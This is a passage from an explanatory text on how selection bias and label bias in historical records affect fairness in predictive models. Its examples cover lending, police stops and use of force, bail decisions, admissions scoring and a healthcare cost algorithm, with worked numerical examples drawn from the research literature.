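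The strong form should be rare in lending, because a bank that wants to be repaid will prefer high scores in both groups. In the **weak** form, both groups shift in the same direction but by different amounts. It also requires a range of thresholds within which Δ₀ is greater than Δ₁, even when the two groups have different thresholds. Any adjusted model whose thresholds both fall in that range disadvantages the protected group. In the table, for example, the shift at the three highest scores is −3 to −6 points for S = 0 and −20 to −30 points for S = 1.

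Kallus and Zhou demonstrate the weak form with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them in an underprivileged group (S = 1). Each applicant has a number of bank accounts, X₁, and a number of late payments, X₂, both on a standardized scale. The averages of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0 in the S = 0 group and 0 and 1 in the underprivileged group. The chance of repaying is

- σ(X₁ − X₂) for S = 0,
- σ(1.25X₁ − X₂) for S = 1,

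where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The simulated bank uses the same formulas to approve loans, so an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying has a 70% chance of approval. The researchers then hid the outcomes of everyone the bank refused.

They calculated a score from X₁ and X₂, without using group membership, and adjusted it to satisfy equal opportunity among approved applicants. Any adjustment that gave both groups a true positive rate between 0.58 and 0.95 on the recorded cases still disadvantaged the underprivileged group in the full population. For any threshold applied to the S = 0 group, the underprivileged group's threshold was higher than it would have been with complete data.

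At this simulated bank, two applicants with the same chance of repaying have the same chance of getting a loan, so the bank isn't biased in the sense defined at the start. By the formulas, about two thirds of the S = 0 group would repay and about two thirds get loans, so the approved applicants look much like the group as a whole. In the underprivileged group both figures are about one third, and the approved applicants are a more select set. Kallus and Zhou summarize their result as "bias in, bias out", but a difference in how selective the bank is with each group is enough to produce that result, even if prejudice doesn't cause the difference.

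The result also depends on which attribute the bank selects on. In a test with real credit card records, Kallus and Zhou treated the accepted applicants as the full population and compared people below and above the median age of about 32. When they removed the tenth of people with the lowest incomes, models adjusted on the remaining records disadvantaged the younger group over a range of thresholds. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the adjusted models disadvantaged the older group. Older people in the data tended to have higher incomes but also larger households.

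### Reweighting the recorded cases

The remedy Kallus and Zhou propose is to count a recorded person more heavily if similar people were unlikely to enter the records. When the bank's applicants are the full population, the weight is

1 / P(H = 1 | X, S).

This is the same idea as the propensity weights in the child-welfare example. In the table, the officers approved 2 of the 25 protected repayers with a score of 0.6, so each of those two counts as 12.5 people. With these weights the protected group again has 25 repayers at every score. The model's true positive rate for the group drops from 80% to 50%, and the bank can see that it should lower the threshold to 0.7.

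One of the two things the bank needs for this is data on the full population. It can work out how likely each kind of applicant was to get a loan only if it kept the applications it refused. An organization without such records can use a separate dataset that describes the population, and compare how common each kind of person is in that dataset and in its own records.

The other assumption is that whether an outcome is missing depends only on recorded attributes. This is the assumption about identical files from the child-welfare example, applied to loans. Statisticians call it "missing at random", although the chance that an outcome is missing can differ greatly between kinds of people. Kallus and Zhou give an example where the assumption fails because some applicants take a loan elsewhere, and their chance of doing so is related to their creditworthiness.

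Even if the assumption holds, the estimate can be unreliable. In the example, two people account for a quarter of the protected group's weighted total.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

A lender that keeps making loans can also predict the missing outcomes and update those predictions as new repayments arrive. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* analyzes how this affects a fairness measure. A lender that ignores the missing outcomes and checks its own approvals using only approved applicants cannot detect a violation of equal opportunity, because the true positive rate is 100% in both groups by definition.

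With predictions filled in, the lender sees an observed disparity. If the measure is the difference between the groups' repayment rates, then

observed disparity = true disparity + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

Here rₛ is the share of group s that the lender refuses, and εₛ is how far the predictions overstate repayment among those people. Suppose the protected group's true repayment rate is 10 points lower than the other group's. The lender refuses 60% of the protected group and overstates their repayment by 20 points, which adds 12 points to the group's observed rate. It refuses 20% of the other group and overstates their repayment by 10 points, which adds 2 points to that group's rate. The observed disparity is −10 + 12 − 2 = 0, so the lender sees no gap. For equal opportunity, the errors multiply each group's true positive rate instead of adding to a difference, but they can also hide a gap.

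The formula also implies that the true difference in repayment rates stays below 5 points if the observed difference and the prediction term (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀) are both below 2.5 points. The lender can't observe ε directly, because ε concerns people the lender refused. The paper estimates it from people accepted under current or earlier policies, weighted to resemble the refused, and adds a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the lender collects more data and grows as the accepted and refused applicants become less alike. This method works only if everyone the lender might refuse had some chance of being accepted, so the lender has to make some risky loans to get the data.

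The paper builds these conditions into a learning algorithm and tests it on three semi-simulated problems, with a 5-point limit on the disparity. In the lending test, applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10, which go up by one after a repayment and down by one after a default. A method that only maximized profit, and three others that measured fairness or other constraints among accepted applicants, left gaps of 30 to 41 points in the true positive rate. The new algorithm left an average gap of 3 points, compared with 5 for an older method given every applicant's true outcome.

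Fairness cost the new algorithm here about 60% of the profit that the profit-maximizing one made. In a test on bail decisions, it left a 5-point gap in accuracy, compared with 6 to 13 points for the other methods. In a test on school admissions, no method met the limit. The groups' pass rates differed by 12 points under both the new algorithm and the method given every outcome.

### New York's street stops

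Police records are harder to correct than a bank's, because the police keep no records of the people they don't stop. The best-known example is New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme. It allows officers to stop people in public, question them and possibly search them on reasonable suspicion of a crime, a weaker standard than an arrest requires. After each stop, the officer files a report with the person's race and other characteristics, the location, and the reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movement".

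Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. In August 2013, a federal court ruled on racial discrimination in the programme in *Floyd v. City of New York*. Stops fell from more than 500,000 in 2012 to about 45,000 in 2014.

Kallus and Zhou used these records to train a model for choosing whom to stop and search for weapons. H = 1 now means that an officer stopped the person, which is bad for them. Y = 1 means that the person is innocent, in the sense that a search would find no weapon. The police would search everyone the model doesn't predict to be innocent. Kallus and Zhou adjusted the model so that it targeted 11% of the innocent people of each race in the stop records. They then used reweighting to estimate the rates for the whole city.

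| | Innocent people targeted, stop records | Innocent people targeted, city | Armed people missed, stop records | Armed people missed, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 19% | 13% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 13% | 12% |

An innocent white Hispanic person in the city would be almost twice as likely to be targeted as an innocent white person. The researchers also tried equalized odds, which made the two error rates the same for every race in the stop records, at 14% and 20%. Among innocent people in the city, the model would then target 15% of white people, 17% of Black people, 19% of Black Hispanic people and 22% of white Hispanic people.

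The city figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The population is the city's residents.** The researchers took the number of residents of each race in each police precinct from a 2010 census survey. Commuters and visitors don't count where they work or walk.
- **Everything else is the same as in the stops.** Within each precinct and race, they assumed that sex, the type of location and the 30 recorded reasons for suspicion are distributed among residents as they are among people the police stopped. This is hard to believe, since most residents aren't doing anything an officer would write down as suspicious.
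- **The outcomes are missing at random.** People with the same recorded attributes must be equally likely to carry a weapon whether or not an officer stopped them. If officers in a quiet precinct stop people only on strong evidence, and the form doesn't capture all of it, the model will exaggerate the danger from everyone else there.

They also capped the weights at 10, which limits the influence of rarely stopped kinds of people but makes the correction incomplete.

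Each rate in the table is calculated within one race, so the reweighting changes only the mix of precincts. The city columns estimate what the error rates would be if each racial group's stops were spread across precincts as its residents are. They show that equal rates in the stop records can depend on where the police made the stops, but they are a weak basis for predicting how many innocent New Yorkers the model would target.

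The equal 11% rates would be more relevant if officers used the model only as a second check on people they had already decided to stop, as Goel, Rao and Shroff suggested in 2016. Residual unfairness also doesn't always increase with police bias. In a simulation on the same data, described in the next section, a more biased police force produces a more lenient model under some conditions.

### Bias in the stop itself

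Stop records can also hide discrimination in what officers do after the stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, study the use of force, so Y = 1 now means an officer used force, a bad outcome. Their unit of analysis is the encounter, which is any occasion when an officer sees a civilian, even if the officer does nothing.

Knox and colleagues sort encounters into four types by whom the officer would stop: anybody (as with an assault in progress), only a minority civilian, only a white civilian, or nobody. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 encounters with minority civilians and 1,000 with white civilians. It leaves out the third type, which they assume doesn't occur.

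| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents, where officers stop anybody | 100 stops, 40 with force | 100 stops, 40 with force |
| Minor incidents, where officers stop only minorities | no stops | 100 stops, 10 with force |
| All recorded stops | 100 stops, 40 with force | 200 stops, 50 with force |
| Force per stop | 40% | 25% |
| Force per encounter | 4% | 5% |

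Minority civilians face more force, and 10 of the 50 incidents happened only because officers stopped people they would have ignored had they been white. These extra stops are for minor things, so they lower the minority group's rate of force per stop. Someone with only the stop records would therefore conclude that officers are gentler with minorities, and a model trained on those records and given only the person's group would predict force less often for minority civilians.

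Let f₁ and f₀ be the rates of force per stop for minority and white civilians, and let ρ be the share of minority stops that wouldn't have happened to a white person. If the people in the minority stops had been white, a share ρ of them would have walked on without any force, and the rest would have faced force at the rate f₀. The effect of race on force among minority stops is therefore

f₁ − (1 − ρ)f₀.

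In the example this is 25% − 0.5 × 40% = 5%, or 10 of the 200 stops. A researcher who just subtracts f₀ from f₁ assumes that ρ is zero.

The method assumes that no stops happen only to white people, that officers record every stop in which they use force, and that, after accounting for recorded circumstances, officers meet minority and white civilians in comparable situations. ρ can't be estimated from the records, so Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research. One study of stops and arrests implied that 32% of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory. Another found that searches of white people turned up evidence more often than searches of similar Black people, which implied at least 34%.

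They applied this to about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already analysed. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. Assuming officers never discriminated in whom they stopped, the estimated share of those incidents due to race is about 10%. With the correction, it is 39%. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), the researchers reported that one table of results for Black civilians had used 0.35 for ρ instead of 0.32. Fixing the error changed the numbers slightly but none of the conclusions.

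Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, suggest comparing the risk of force per encounter as a ratio, which avoids having to know ρ:

true risk ratio = (f₁ / f₀) × (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian) / (odds that an encounter does).

In the invented example, f₁/f₀ is 0.625. Multiplying it by the odds for stops, 2, and dividing by the odds for encounters, 1, gives the true ratio of 1.25, which equals 5% divided by 4%. For Black and white civilians in the New York data, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29. The corrected ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey the researchers used to estimate whom officers encounter.

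Those large ratios deserve caution because the surveys describe residents or people who reported contact with the police, and nobody counted the encounters. The citywide estimates don't adjust for where encounters took place. Zhao and colleagues call the surveys crude approximations but think it highly implausible that omitted factors explain the whole difference. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of using population figures at all, because police often stop people who live somewhere else. The same objection applies to Kallus and Zhou's city estimates.

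Zhao and colleagues also prove that the average effect of race among stopped people can suggest discrimination against white people even if officers discriminate against minorities both in stopping people and in using force. This requires that officers would stop some people only if they were white, a possibility that Knox and colleagues rule out.

In a newer reply, *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) question whether officers meet minority and white civilians in comparable situations. They compared New York stops of young men made in the same recorded circumstances, such as precinct, season and time of day. But some officers may patrol blocks with more minority residents and also be readier to use force on anyone. That would produce a racial gap in force even if no officer treated anyone differently because of race.

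Leavitt and colleagues calculated how strong this pattern would have to be to undermine the evidence of discrimination in force. If officers never discriminate in stops, the evidence stops being statistically significant once the odds of meeting a minority civilian differ by a factor of 1.06 between encounters in the same circumstances. With ρ at 0.34, the factor is 1.33, the difference between a 50% and a 57% chance. Allowing for biased stops therefore makes the finding more robust, but that factor is still small, and about 77% of the encounters were in areas mixed enough for a difference of that size. They stress that this leaves the cause of the gap uncertain and is not evidence that officers treat people equally.

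Most of these disagreements are about people who never appear in the records. Knox and colleagues propose studying traffic stops instead, because highway cameras photograph every passing car. Researchers could match the number plates to police records to see which drivers the officers let pass. They would then know how many encounters officers had with each group, although incidents as rare as police shootings might happen too seldom to study this way.

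## Police searches and hiring: when the model copies the bias and when it reverses it

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias, contrary to the common warning "bias in, bias out". In its account of police searches, the more biased officers are against Black pedestrians, the lower the risk that a model trained on the search results assigns to Black pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Under bias inheritance, the model becomes harsher on a group as the officers become more biased against it. Which one occurs depends on what developers have the model predict and whose records they train it on.

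### How more biased searches lead to lower predictions

Here S = 1 marks Black pedestrians, H = 1 means that an officer searched the person, and Y = 1 means that the person is carrying contraband. The officer sees the recorded attributes X, such as age and location, and also things that nobody records, such as how nervous the person seems. Rambachan and Roth call the unrecorded things U. The officer searches if

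P(Y = 1 | X, U, S) ≥ c − τS.

The threshold is c for white pedestrians and c − τ for Black pedestrians, so a larger τ means more bias. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The officer estimates risk accurately but acts as if searching a Black person brought an extra reward.

Suppose 100 Black pedestrians have identical files. An officer looking at the pedestrians can tell that 20 have a 50% chance of carrying contraband, 30 have a 20% chance and 50 have a 4% chance. In total, 18 are carrying contraband. Another 100 pedestrians, all white, have the same file and the same mix of risks.

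If officers search anyone with a risk of at least 40%, they search the 20 riskiest people in each group and find contraband on half of them. The model has no record of what made those people look suspicious, so it predicts a 50% risk for everyone with this file. If officers lower the threshold for Black pedestrians to 15%, they also search the 30 people with a 20% risk and find contraband on 16 of 50 in total, so the prediction for Black pedestrians falls to 32%. If they search every Black pedestrian, the prediction falls to the true figure of 18%. The prediction for white pedestrians stays at 50%.

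Theorem 1 generalizes this. For any file, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians never rises as τ rises, and the predicted risk for white pedestrians doesn't change. This is because a lower threshold only adds people whose risk is below that of everyone the officers were already searching, so the average can't go up. If the police then searched everyone whose predicted risk was above a fixed cutoff, more bias among the original officers would lead to fewer searches of Black pedestrians, or the same number.

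The theorem compares models trained on the records of more and less biased officers. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether any of these models is fair. They argue only that if a search rule based on biased officers' records is unfair to Black pedestrians, one based on unbiased officers' records would be at least as unfair, because it would treat Black pedestrians more harshly and white pedestrians the same.

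Reversal also depends on officers using U, the information that isn't in the file. If they used only the file, they would search either everyone with a given file or no one. A lower threshold would then lead them to search people with other files, but it wouldn't change the rate of contraband among people with any file that already led to a search.

### The choice of label

The developers could instead train the model to predict the search, H. Or they could train it to predict Y × H, which is 1 if an officer searched the person and found contraband, and 0 for everyone else. This treats anyone who wasn't searched as carrying nothing. The table shows what each model would predict for the 100 Black pedestrians.

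| Search threshold for Black pedestrians | Searched | Found carrying | Predicted Y, trained on people searched | Predicted H, trained on everyone | Predicted Y × H, trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no bias) | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 15% | 50 | 16 | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| 0% | 100 | 18 | 18% | 100% | 18% |

The predictions for white pedestrians are always those in the top row. With Y × H as the label, the prediction for Black pedestrians gets closer to the truth as bias increases. The prediction for white pedestrians stays at 10% because officers never find the contraband on the eight white carriers they don't search. The model therefore rates Black pedestrians as riskier even though the true risks are equal.

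Rambachan and Roth prove inheritance for H and Y × H in their Theorems 2 and 3, and summarize the three cases:

| Label | Training records | As officers become more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Y | People searched | Bias reversal |
| H | Everyone | Bias inheritance |
| Y × H | Everyone | Bias inheritance |

Bias affects only who is in the training data when the label is Y, but when the label is H or Y × H, everyone is in the data and bias affects the labels. Developers of hiring software often use H, and some medical models use Y × H.

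All three results assume that officers record Y honestly. If they plant evidence on Black pedestrians, or ignore what they find on white ones, Y is biased too and the reversal may not occur.

### Undoing searches in New York's records

Rambachan and Roth tested this on the New York stop records that Kallus and Zhou had used. The records for 2008 to 2013 cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. The researchers kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, for whom they knew whether the officer had found contraband. They treated age, sex, build, time and location as X, and the officer's stated reasons for the stop as U.

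They split the searches at random into two parts and used one to estimate each person's risk from X, U and race. In the other part, they hid the outcome for anyone whose estimated risk was below a threshold for that person's race, as if the search had never happened. They then trained the three models on the remaining searches, without U.

They repeated this with different pairs of thresholds. The simulated officers always searched 50% of the people, but the Black share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95% across the pairs. As bias increased, the model of Y placed a smaller fraction of Black people in the riskier half, while the models of H and Y × H placed a larger fraction there, as the theorems predict.

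The simulated officers exactly followed the theory's threshold rule, so the test can't show whether real officers do. It shows that the results hold with a finite number of records and an ordinary logistic regression. The design also departs from Theorem 1 because the total number of searches was fixed. Each extra search of a Black person replaced a search of a white person, so the threshold for white people must have risen. That would raise the predicted risk for white people, which also helps push Black people out of the riskier half.

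### Hiring, unreliable judgement and models without race

A biased hiring manager sets a higher threshold for Black applicants, so fewer of them are hired and enter the data. Rambachan and Roth show that the model reverses the bias in this case too. Suppose 100 Black applicants have the same résumé, but an interview reveals that 20 have a 90% chance of doing the job well, 30 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 30% chance. A manager who requires at least a 50% chance hires 50 people, of whom 36 do well, so a model trained on their performance predicts 72% for this résumé. A manager who requires at least an 80% chance hires only 20, of whom 18 do well, and the prediction rises to 90%.

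The true figure for all 100 is 51%. More bias therefore makes the prediction less accurate in hiring, whereas in the search example it made the prediction for Black pedestrians more accurate. In both cases the prediction shifts in favour of the group the humans were biased against. By the same reasoning, if a college uses affirmative action to admit a group more readily, a model trained on admitted students' grades may become less favourable to that group.

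Employers might not want a model that reverses bias. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits of a firm that hires from a disadvantaged group using either a model of performance or a model of a prejudiced manager's past decisions. Jin proves that the two are equally profitable at only one level of prejudice. Below that level, the performance model is more profitable. Above it, the model that copies the manager is more profitable, so a firm that cared only about profit would copy the prejudice where it had been strongest. Roughly speaking, a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional people, so the performance model overrates everyone else and the firm hires too many unqualified applicants. The model that copies the manager avoids those losses by rejecting nearly everybody.

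Real officers and managers also make mistakes. Rambachan and Roth prove that the reversal still occurs when an officer's estimates contain random errors, provided the errors are unrelated to Y and U among people with the same file and race and follow a suitable distribution, such as the normal. They caution that discrimination may have other effects if it comes from stereotypes or from judgements that are noisier for one group.

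Leaving race out of the model changes nothing if the other attributes reveal it perfectly. Otherwise, the gap between the groups' average predictions can move in the opposite direction. For example, suppose nearly all white pedestrians have one kind of file and nearly all Black pedestrians have another. If the extra searches fall on the few Black pedestrians with the mostly white kind of file, the model lowers its prediction for everyone with that kind of file, and white pedestrians get most of the benefit. Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce discrimination.

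### Why residual unfairness can occur in the same data

Bias reversal is compatible with the residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou found, because the two results concern different questions. Rambachan and Roth apply one cutoff to unadjusted predictions and ask how a model's treatment of a group changes as the officers become more biased. Kallus and Zhou adjust a single model's thresholds so that it looks fair in the records, then ask whether it treats two groups equally in the full population.

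The two papers also make different assumptions about what the decision-maker sees. Kallus and Zhou assume that outcomes are missing at random, so bias changes how common each score is in the records but leaves the scores correct. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers act on information missing from the records, so the scores are wrong too.

Both effects can appear in the same records. Suppose each group has 122 pedestrians, whose files are of three kinds, and officers search white pedestrians whose risk is at least 30% and Black pedestrians whose risk is at least 10%.

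| File | Manner | People in each group | Carrying contraband | Risk | Whom officers search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nervous | 20 | 10 | 50% | Both groups |
| A | Calm | 12 | 2 | 17% | Black pedestrians only |
| B | Nervous | 15 | 5 | 33% | Both groups |
| B | Calm | 10 | 0 | 0% | Nobody |
| C | Nervous | 35 | 5 | 14% | Black pedestrians only |
| C | Calm | 30 | 0 | 0% | Nobody |

The model uses a person's file and race but has no data on whether the person looked nervous. For file A, it predicts a risk of 50% for white pedestrians (10 of 20 searched) and 38% for Black pedestrians (12 of 32). If the police flag everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, they flag white pedestrians with file A but not Black pedestrians with the same file, which is an example of bias reversal.

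Suppose the police adjust the thresholds so that the model flags half of the innocent people in each group's search records. The records contain 20 innocent white people, 10 of whom have file A, so the model flags white people with file A. They also contain 60 innocent Black people, of whom 20 have file A, 10 have file B and 30 have file C, so the model flags Black people with file A or B. Each group has 100 innocent people in total, and the table shows how many of them the model flags.

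| | Innocent white people flagged | Innocent Black people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Officers use the 30% threshold for everyone, either rule | 20% | 20% |
| Biased officers, one cutoff | 20% | 0% |
| Biased officers, adjusted thresholds | 20% | 40% |

The biased officers searched many innocent Black people with the low-risk file C. The model doesn't flag these people, so their presence in the records makes the adjusted rule look lenient.

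### Using bail judges to measure bias

The reweighting that Kallus and Zhou recommend fails when decision-makers act on unrecorded information. Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, which gives researchers a way around this problem. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses this to study New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial, with the same method that Baron and colleagues applied to Michigan's child-welfare screeners. Here H = 1 means that the judge released the defendant, and Y = 1 means that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released.

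Judges release white defendants more often than Black ones. To test whether this is discrimination, Arnold and colleagues compare defendants with the same Y. But nobody knows Y for the defendants whom judges detained.

As in Michigan, the researchers estimate each group's overall misconduct rate by extrapolating from the most lenient decision-makers. Suppose judges who release 80% of a group have a misconduct rate of 28% among the people they release, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 32%. Extending a straight line through those points gives an estimate of 36% for a judge who released everybody.

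Given each group's misconduct rate, researchers can reweight the released defendants to give both groups the same mix of risks. Let μₛ be the rate in group s and μ the rate overall. A released defendant who commits no misconduct counts as (1 − μ)/(1 − μₛ) people, and one who does counts as μ/μₛ. The table uses invented figures for a judge who releases 90% of the defendants who would commit no misconduct and 50% of the others, whatever their race. The groups are equally large, so μ is 40%.

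| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 30% | 50% |
| Released, no misconduct | 63% | 45% |
| Released, misconduct | 15% | 25% |
| Release rate | 78% | 70% |
| Release rate after reweighting | 74% | 74% |

The 8-point gap disappears after reweighting, so this judge doesn't discriminate by the researchers' definition.

In 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, 268 judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in comparable courts and times. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was still 4.2 points by the most conservative estimate. There is evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a clue to risk.

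The method works even if judges use unrecorded information, but the result depends on the extrapolation being right. The method also takes potential misconduct as given, so if the police arrest Black people more readily, released Black defendants will have more new arrests, and the method will count this as higher risk.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applies the same idea to a model trained to predict misconduct using only released defendants, without race as an input. The model was set to recommend releasing 73% of all defendants, the same share the judges released. It recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An auditor who checked only released defendants would have found a gap 1.2 points smaller, so in this case the missing outcomes hid little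 of the discrimination.

The 7.9-point gap shows that a model trained on outcomes selected by biased judges can still discriminate substantially. Bias reversal alone should make the model lenient toward Black defendants. If judges are stricter with Black defendants, those they release should be safer than one would expect from their files, which lowers the model's risk predictions for Black defendants. The gap doesn't refute bias reversal, because nobody knows what the model would have recommended if the judges had been unbiased.

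*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) traces such gaps to the model's inputs. For example, Black defendants are more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and a conviction raises the model's risk score. The researchers estimate these differences with the bail-judge method and subtract them from the inputs. A conventional model's risk scores were 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjustment removed this gap, and the corrected model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower because the method also corrects for the missing outcomes. However, the adjustment uses each defendant's race, which may be unlawful.

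### Models trained on admission decisions

When an organization has no usable outcomes, it may train a model on past human judgements. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested how much bias such a model inherits. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then added a known bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

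They converted the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and trained a model to predict the biased scores. The model didn't receive the applicant's gender, but it could be inferred from the embeddings. Given the embeddings of one man's and one woman's application, a second model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

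To measure the model's bias, the researchers used a language model to make a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. They prove that the average difference between the two predictions is

baseline difference + 2b × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male).

The change in probability was 0.91, so when b is 2.5 the added bias gives the male version an advantage of about 4.6 points. If the program had admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, it would have admitted almost no women.

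The baseline difference was −0.64 points, give or take 0.56, so the model slightly favoured women even when b was zero. Isley and colleagues think this comes from omitted variables. If women do more public service, officers value it, and the embeddings don't capture it well, the model will use signs of gender as a stand-in for public service, even if the officers' scores are fair. Isley and colleagues point out that omitted variables could also have led a hiring tool at Amazon to penalize résumés containing words like "women's", a penalty most people blamed on biased hiring records.

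The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. One remedy averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This removes the model's apparent preference for women, but that preference was making up for missing information, so women end up with scores that are too low. Removing names and pronouns before making the embeddings didn't hide gender, since a model could still pick out the woman's application from a pair 81% of the time.

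The researchers instead worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 measures, such as coursework and work experience, and had language models score every application on each. A model trained on these scores showed almost no bias at any value of b, and it selected more gender-balanced and higher-scoring classes than any other method. Adding the embeddings back made the model better at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the original ones.

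The test favors the rubric because the same admissions office helped write the rubric and supplied the scores that counted as true, and because the added bias depended only on gender. When the researchers instead gave extra points to economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom are men, the rubric model treated male and female versions alike but selected weaker classes as the bias grew. The rubric includes a student's major, so the model could learn to overvalue it.

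A developer may not know whether bias changed the labels or changed who is in the data. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) show that the same fairness correction can help in one case and harm in the other. They imagine a fair world in which both groups have the same rate of favourable labels. Label bias then flips some labels, and selection bias drops some records, with probabilities that depend only on a person's group and true label.

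Suppose half of each group has a degree. In both groups, 80% of people with a degree are qualified for a job and 20% of people without one are, so half of each group is qualified. Now suppose the records lose half of the qualified people in the protected group. Of every 100 members, 30 with a degree and 45 without one remain. A model that correctly predicts 80% and 20% will give the remaining members an average of 44%, compared with 50% for the other group. A developer who insists on demographic parity in these records will push the protected group's predictions above their correct values. Label bias doesn't cause this problem because it leaves the mix of people unchanged, so the correct model still averages 50% in both groups.

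Favier and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests on artificial data. Of the methods they tried, training a model to hide group membership worked best under label bias but poorly under selection bias. Reweighing the records should in theory suit selection bias, but it did worse than they expected, perhaps because of the type of model they combined it with. They also prove that when a dataset is consistent with one of these kinds of bias, more than one pattern of flipped labels or dropped records could have produced it. The developer therefore needs some outside knowledge of how people made the records. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for instance, the tax authority's fraud data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report foreigners.

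## Medical care: costs and diagnoses that depend on whom doctors treat and test

A hospital's records show what it spent on each patient and which illnesses its doctors diagnosed. Developers often use spending or diagnoses as the label when they build a model to predict who needs care. But the records can show low spending on a very ill patient who got little treatment, or no diagnosis for one who was never tested.

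### A score that predicted cost well and understated illness

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

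The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It didn't use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

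The software predicted each patient's total medical cost for the coming year about equally well for both races. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration on cost would have found little wrong. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

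The score could predict cost accurately and still understate how ill Black patients were relative to white patients, because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $12,000 a year, so a model that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score. The model does not need race as an input for this to happen, because its inputs include last year's costs, which already reflect the lower spending.

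Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis.

The average costs don't show this, because Black patients were also sicker. They had 1.9 active conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the extra illness raised their costs by more than the lower spending reduced them. Their average cost was therefore higher, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, and someone who saw only the averages might think they were getting more care than they needed. The voucher gap in World 1 disappeared from the housing figures in a similar way.

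No single human decision corresponds to H here. Obermeyer and colleagues mention obstacles that insurance doesn't remove, such as transport, work and child care, as well as discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

### Changing the label

To see how the score affected the program, the researchers simulated a version without the gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

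That simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model can know in advance. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in their label and found a smaller effect. The table shows the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
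|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict, but none was far behind on the others. The Black share nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom, so the choice of label mattered more than a comparison of accuracy alone might suggest.

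Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band of scores.

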